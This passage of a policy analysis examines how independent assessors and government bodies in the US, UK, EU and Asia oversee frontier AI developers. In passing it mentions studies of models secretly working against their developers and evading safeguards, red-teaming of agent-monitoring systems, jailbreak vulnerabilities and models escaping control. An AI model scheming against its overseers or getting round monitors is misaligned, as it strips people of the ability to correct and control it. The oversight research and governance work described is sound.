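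Someone who read only the public report could not have known how close the company thought it was. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. Outside reviewers can evidently tell the public more than the company does, but this does not show that they can change what it builds.

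Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of experts might have reached a different view. McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the removals, saying the material was commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up, which would increase the danger. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders cannot tell whether commercial interest or safety decided the matter, because both favoured secrecy.

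Money could also affect an evaluator's independence. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it access to their models and free use of them, and it would struggle to do its work without these. Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, has closer ties. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. That investment would give Accenture more to lose from a damaging report than METR has.

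### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The details below come mainly from the company's announcement and the assessors' statements, which thezvi quotes at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
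|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with restrictions on using what employees tell them |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
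| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already happened inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI is providing unreleased models, training data and monitoring records that outsiders could not otherwise obtain. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

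The restrictions on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work.

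If an approved engineer tells Apollo that a manager cut a safety test short to meet a deadline, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That is better than silence, but the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The engineer would also have to trust that her managers could not work out who had spoken. Her colleagues know that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers after a dispute about sharing information with outsiders.

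Those three researchers are among the programme's critics. Tomek Korbak called Altman's pledge of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that, before he left, outside assessors were bargaining over small improvements in access, although Altman had publicly promised far more. Both men are in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point. Assessors can talk only to approved staff and have no Slack account, and an employee under those restrictions would struggle to do the job.

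Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessment teams, and may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which gives the magazine a motive to criticise the company. Goodfire's independence is also open to question because OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information. Goodfire turned the idea down, but its work at OpenAI still looks more like a research contract than an inspection.

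OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can request a formal statement about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors will have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

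The company also has a reasonable security argument. Every outsider with a login gives thieves another way in, and assessors are smaller organisations with fewer defences. METR reports that attackers stole one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks are a good reason to give assessors company computers and withhold model weights from them, but a much weaker reason to control which employees they may talk to.

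OpenAI had proposals to work from, although nobody had settled on a standard, as Anthropic also pointed out in September. In October METR had asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework that defined four levels of assurance an audit could provide, developed by AVERI, which is led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. Anthropic had also shown a month earlier that a developer could accept much broader access.

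The limited programmes can still find real faults. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models for a METR pilot on the risks of AI agents used inside the companies (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that watch for misbehaving agents at Anthropic, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, finding new vulnerabilities both times. An assessor with a narrow task can therefore be very useful to the engineers, even if she learns little about how the company is run.

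None of OpenAI's four initial assessments will check whether the company follows its own safety policy, a task Anthropic had described as part of an embedded evaluator's job. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, that would come closer to such a check. Transluce would receive information on how test results affect release decisions, so it may be able to see what happens when a bad result arrives shortly before a launch.

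## Where governments have placed their AI safety bodies

Outside assessors can work inside an AI developer only with the developer's permission. A government body has a stronger position in principle, because companies don't fund it and could be legally required to cooperate with it. But most governments have put their AI safety bodies inside organisations that also promote AI, and few have given these bodies power over developers. The oldest of them opened in November 2023, so many claims about how their placement affects their work are still predictions.

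### One American unit, three names

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops methods of measurement. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said it would evaluate and enhance American innovation. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute and puts no duties on companies.

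The 2025 change mattered more, because it gave the unit a second role. In a May 2026 announcement, CAISI described itself as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research. Carrigan found that agencies tend to perform worse when they have to help and restrain the same people. CAISI has a milder form of this problem, since it cannot restrain anyone. But it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it needs them to keep giving it access to their models.

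The testing itself seems to have continued. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often removed a model's safeguards first so that testers could see what it was capable of. Two sources told Transformer, an AI policy publication, that this work had carried on much as it had under Biden. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues for a stronger unit, and Transformer's main funder also supports AI safety research, but the article reports in detail on how little influence the unit's work had.

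The clearest example is the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government evidently had something close to stop authority and was willing to use it. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among the president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and others. CAISI, whose officials knew the most about the model, seems to have tested it only days before it went offline, and its findings had little influence on whether people could use it.

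CAISI also lost two directors between April and July 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became CAISI's acting head as well, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Paul Christiano was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July, but by September he had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

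Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. CAISI had previously published findings against both foreign and American products. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to obey malicious instructions. That finding also suited the Commerce Department's trade aims, so publishing it was weak evidence of CAISI's independence. The same month, CAISI described flaws it had found in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which the company had already fixed.

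Officials may be staying silent for security reasons, since a report on how well a model attacks software could help attackers. But they could publish the conclusion and withhold the details.

### Moving the testers closer to the president

Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the unit with him: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On 12 October, CNA relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials said CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press'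 *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Critics worry that officials close to the president will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Supporters reply that the unit would gain prominence and perhaps funding.

The critics have stronger evidence that politicians interfere than they have that moving the staff would make interference worse. The White House removed Burns and the administration stopped publication while the unit was still in the Commerce Department, so the department's formal control did not prevent either action. None of these accounts documents officials altering a test result, so that part of the criticism remains a prediction.

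The promised benefits are uncertain too. By October, White House officials had shared control of the unit for about six months, but its regular budget was still $10 million a year and it had no permanent director. The coordination argument is more persuasive, because the White House was already making the important decisions. When officials met to discuss Mythos, a tester in the room could have corrected a mistake about the model immediately, whereas a memo from NIST might have arrived after the decision.

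However, the testers could attend those meetings without reporting to the people who run them. Under an arrangement like BP's, CAISI staff could work in the White House while NIST controlled their pay and decided what to publish. The plan reported in October would move their reporting line as well as their offices.

In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the unit into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year and require a study of whether to move the unit out of NIST. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million and have the unit license private auditors. The largest developers would have to hire one of these auditors but could ignore its advice.

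Some lawmakers have also discussed moving the unit to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's job is to promote growth. This would remove that conflict but might create another. The Defense Department has an interest in using powerful models as well as testing them, and the Energy Department traces its history to the Atomic Energy Commission. A law protecting the unit's existing duties might help only a little, as a similar law did for the Coast Guard after it joined the Department of Homeland Security.

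### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

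None of the four leaders runs a body whose main purpose is to prevent AI accidents. CAISSI's acting head is not on the published lists of members. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in technology. Michael also oversees the Pentagon's AI office, whose head told Executive Gov that its mission is to ensure "decisive military superiority". These leaders can probably get agencies to cooperate, but they would need technical staff to tell them whether a developer's safety claim is sound.

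Trump told the force to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans. Clayton argues that the first aim serves the second. In AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), he says that not being first would increase risks, "particularly from our adversaries". This is a reasonable argument about national security, because a hostile state with much better AI would be dangerous, but it is less convincing about safety, since an American model that escapes its developer's control can do harm whichever country is ahead. If another month of testing could reveal such a fault but would shorten the country's lead by a month, the two aims conflict, and the force has not explained which would take priority.

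Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* described a copy of the force's charter that journalists had obtained, which the White House had not published at the time. Under the charter, the force will consider whether to require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* adds that the force may look at automated alerts. A reporting requirement would help the government notice near misses, which were often missing from the US offshore oil regulator's records.

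The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks, including the possible harm from too much regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. By late November the group had published no findings, and its charter, as reported, gives it no power to stop a release.

So far, it has most clearly affected other parts of the government. The Justice Department has created its own task force, partly as a point of contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that prosecutors should, if asked, notify this task force when they want to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. This could stop two offices from pursuing the same case. It could also give officials responsible for keeping the United States ahead early notice of a case against an American developer, although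 the memorandum creating the task force does not say that it will share such information.

Congress had little part in designing the force. Several influential Republican senators did not know about it before the announcement, according to UA.News. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, said it was no substitute for legislation. Two senators sent a bipartisan letter to both Clayton and Kratsios asking for a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. It is not yet clear which of the two men would be responsible if the approach failed.

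### Who checks developers under the Accord and the June order

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six companies signed in September, the companies are mostly responsible for checking themselves. Each promises to have internal controls, an internal team to test them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from the team and the auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This structure is close to Schuett's three lines model. But the Accord is voluntary and assigns no government body to check compliance. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing still has if developers hire their own evaluators.

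Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, gives the government a larger role in one area of AI safety, the risk of cyberattacks. Security agencies write a classified test of what models can do, and participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes that federal agencies keep the final decision but have the standards assessed by government-funded research centres such as MITRE, which don't depend on developers for money. This would take extra time, but the centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

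The NSA's intelligence work also gives it interests of its own. US media reported in the spring that the agency had obtained Mythos and was testing it, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). The models most likely to cross the agency's threshold are also those it might most want to use. This strengthens the case for a second opinion, though it doesn't mean the agency will misjudge them.

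### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute is in a similar position to CAISI. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI companies and getting public services to use their products. The department appoints the institute's leaders. The institute has no regulatory powers, so developers give it access voluntarily.

In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. His ministry, which runs the institute, was therefore seeking help from a company whose models the institute tests.

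So far there is little sign that this has silenced the institute. In 2024 it reported that every model it had tested was highly vulnerable to simple tricks for bypassing safeguards, though it did not name the models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Developers choose what goes into these reports, so they may leave out findings they dislike. Even so, the institute evidently finds faults in models made by its ministry's commercial partners, and at least some of those faults become public.

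The British institute is also close to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director appointed in September 2025 came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute has not stopped publishing bad news, which suggests that closeness to political leaders or intelligence agencies is not enough to make a body stop.

Money probably explains some of the difference. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer, which adds half of a $10 million loan to CAISI's funding, says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million a year. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff. National interest may also matter, because most of the leading developers are American. A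 report that embarrasses one of them does less harm to Britain than it would to an American administration that wants its companies to win.

### Enforcement and promotion in the EU's AI Office

The European Commission opened its AI Office in 2024 within the department that runs its digital policy. The Commission appoints the office's director. The first, Lucilla Sioli, had led the directorate for AI and digital industry, so the official who had supported European AI companies became responsible for enforcing rules on them. Some of the office's units supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act, while others fund research and encourage businesses to adopt AI.

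Unlike the American and British bodies, the AI Office has enforcement powers over developers. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict the model or take it off the European market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to tell whether the office's work promoting AI makes it lenient in using these powers.

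| | US CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body's aims | Trade and economic growth | Science, technology and their use in the economy | A common digital market and European AI |
| Who chooses the head | Commerce Department, but the White House removed one | The technology ministry | The European Commission |
| Power over a model | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw it and fine its developer |
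| Size | $10 million a year, plus a loan | About $80–90 million a year | More than 125 staff, including those who promote AI |
| Unfavourable results | Published until June 2026 | Published, sometimes without naming the model | No duty to publish model tests |

European governments were protecting their own developers before the EU's AI Office existed. In November 2023 France, home to the promising young developer Mistral, joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the large models covered by the draft AI Act. They asked for self-regulation instead. A completely separate regulator could have faced the same pressure, as with offshore drilling in the United States.

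A good test of the AI Office will be whether it treats Mistral as strictly as it treats American companies, though a difference could have several explanations. American models are generally more capable, so they may deserve more attention. The US government has also threatened tariffs over European technology rules, which gives the Commission a reason to be lenient with American companies too.

### South Korea, Japan and China

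South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded body that develops AI itself. The parent institute recruited the first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security, and planned for about 30 staff. At the launch, Kim described his institute as a partner to Korean companies, not a regulator. The science ministry holds the legal power. It promotes the industry and also enforces the AI law that took effect in January 2026. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. Such a fine is negligible for a large company, so the ministry's willingness to criticise companies in public will matter more.

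Japan set up its AI safety institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry. The same ministry housed the nuclear regulator that failed before the Fukushima accident. The two bodies are only partly comparable, because the nuclear regulator had powers it did not use and the AI institute has none. A 2025 law lets the Japanese government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but it does not provide for fines. The Japanese and South Korean institutes have mostly published guides on how to test models, so they have rarely had to decide whether to publish a finding that would hurt a domestic company.

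In China, different bodies handle international discussion of AI safety and control over AI products. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is a network of universities, think tanks and state-backed laboratories. It has no legal powers, and some of its members build models. The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a chatbot from the public by refusing to register it. It publishes a list of the services it has approved but not its reasons for rejecting others.

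The Cyberspace Administration also enforces the Communist Party's control of online speech, and it checks a model's answers for political content as well as other risks. It has far more authority to stop a launch than CAISI or the British institute. But that authority improves safety only if its reviewers look for the right faults, and a model may pass their review simply because it has learned to avoid certain subjects.

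### Proposals for a single state-led project

Some people would go further and combine AI development, security and safety in one national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted earlier that year that the US government would eventually run such a project, mainly because he thought companies could not protect their models from foreign spies.

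*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) compares one project with several and considers three main effects. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI.

The first was on racing. A single project would end the competition between Western developers, one of the main reasons for rushing safety tests. But it could also alarm China and speed up the race between China and the West. Hadshar and Davidson thought the overall effect was unclear.

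They were also unsure whether a single project would be safer from theft. A government could give it better protection than several companies could afford, but it would be a more valuable target, so rival states might try harder to break in.

They were more confident that combining the projects would concentrate power. Whoever controlled the only leading project would face fewer checks from competitors, customers and other parts of society, and could use very capable AI to gain still more control. Mainly for this reason, they tentatively concluded that combining the projects would be harmful, but they stressed their uncertainty.

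In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also argued against a Manhattan Project for AI. They expected that China would notice such a large project and might sabotage it rather than let the United States gain a decisive lead. Both papers rely mainly on reasoning about how governments would behave. No country has combined its leading AI developers, so nobody can check these predictions directly.

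Earlier state programmes suggest that deadlines can put pressure on safety even without commercial rivals. NASA had no competitor for the space shuttle, yet before Columbia was lost its managers were under pressure to finish part of the International Space Station by a fixed date. Naval Reactors combined performance and safety successfully, but its director was not responsible for delivering ships on time. The leader of a national AI project intended to beat China would be responsible for meeting that kind of deadline.

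Secrecy can be a greater danger. The Soviet state designed, built, ran and regulated its nuclear power stations. In 1983, tests at a plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase a reactor's power instead of reducing it. The designers did not correct the fault, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger when they pressed the emergency shutdown button in April 1986. A less secretive system might still have delayed an expensive repair, but more people would have known the reactor needed it.

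Several developers can now learn from one another's mistakes, and evaluators such as METR can compare their models. Safety researchers who lose an argument can move to another developer and describe what they saw. In a single classified project, a researcher who left would have nowhere else to do the same work and could be prosecuted for explaining why she resigned.

A government that built such a project anyway could keep some independent checks by giving an outside technical authority the power to refuse a training run, as the Navy's submarine programme does for certification, and by letting cleared assessors from another branch of government report to the legislature. A government could instead get some of the benefits without combining the developers, for example by helping each company protect its model weights and requiring all of them to report dangerous incidents. If this failed,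 it could still merge the companies later, but separating them would be much harder once their staff, chips and secrets belonged to one organisation.
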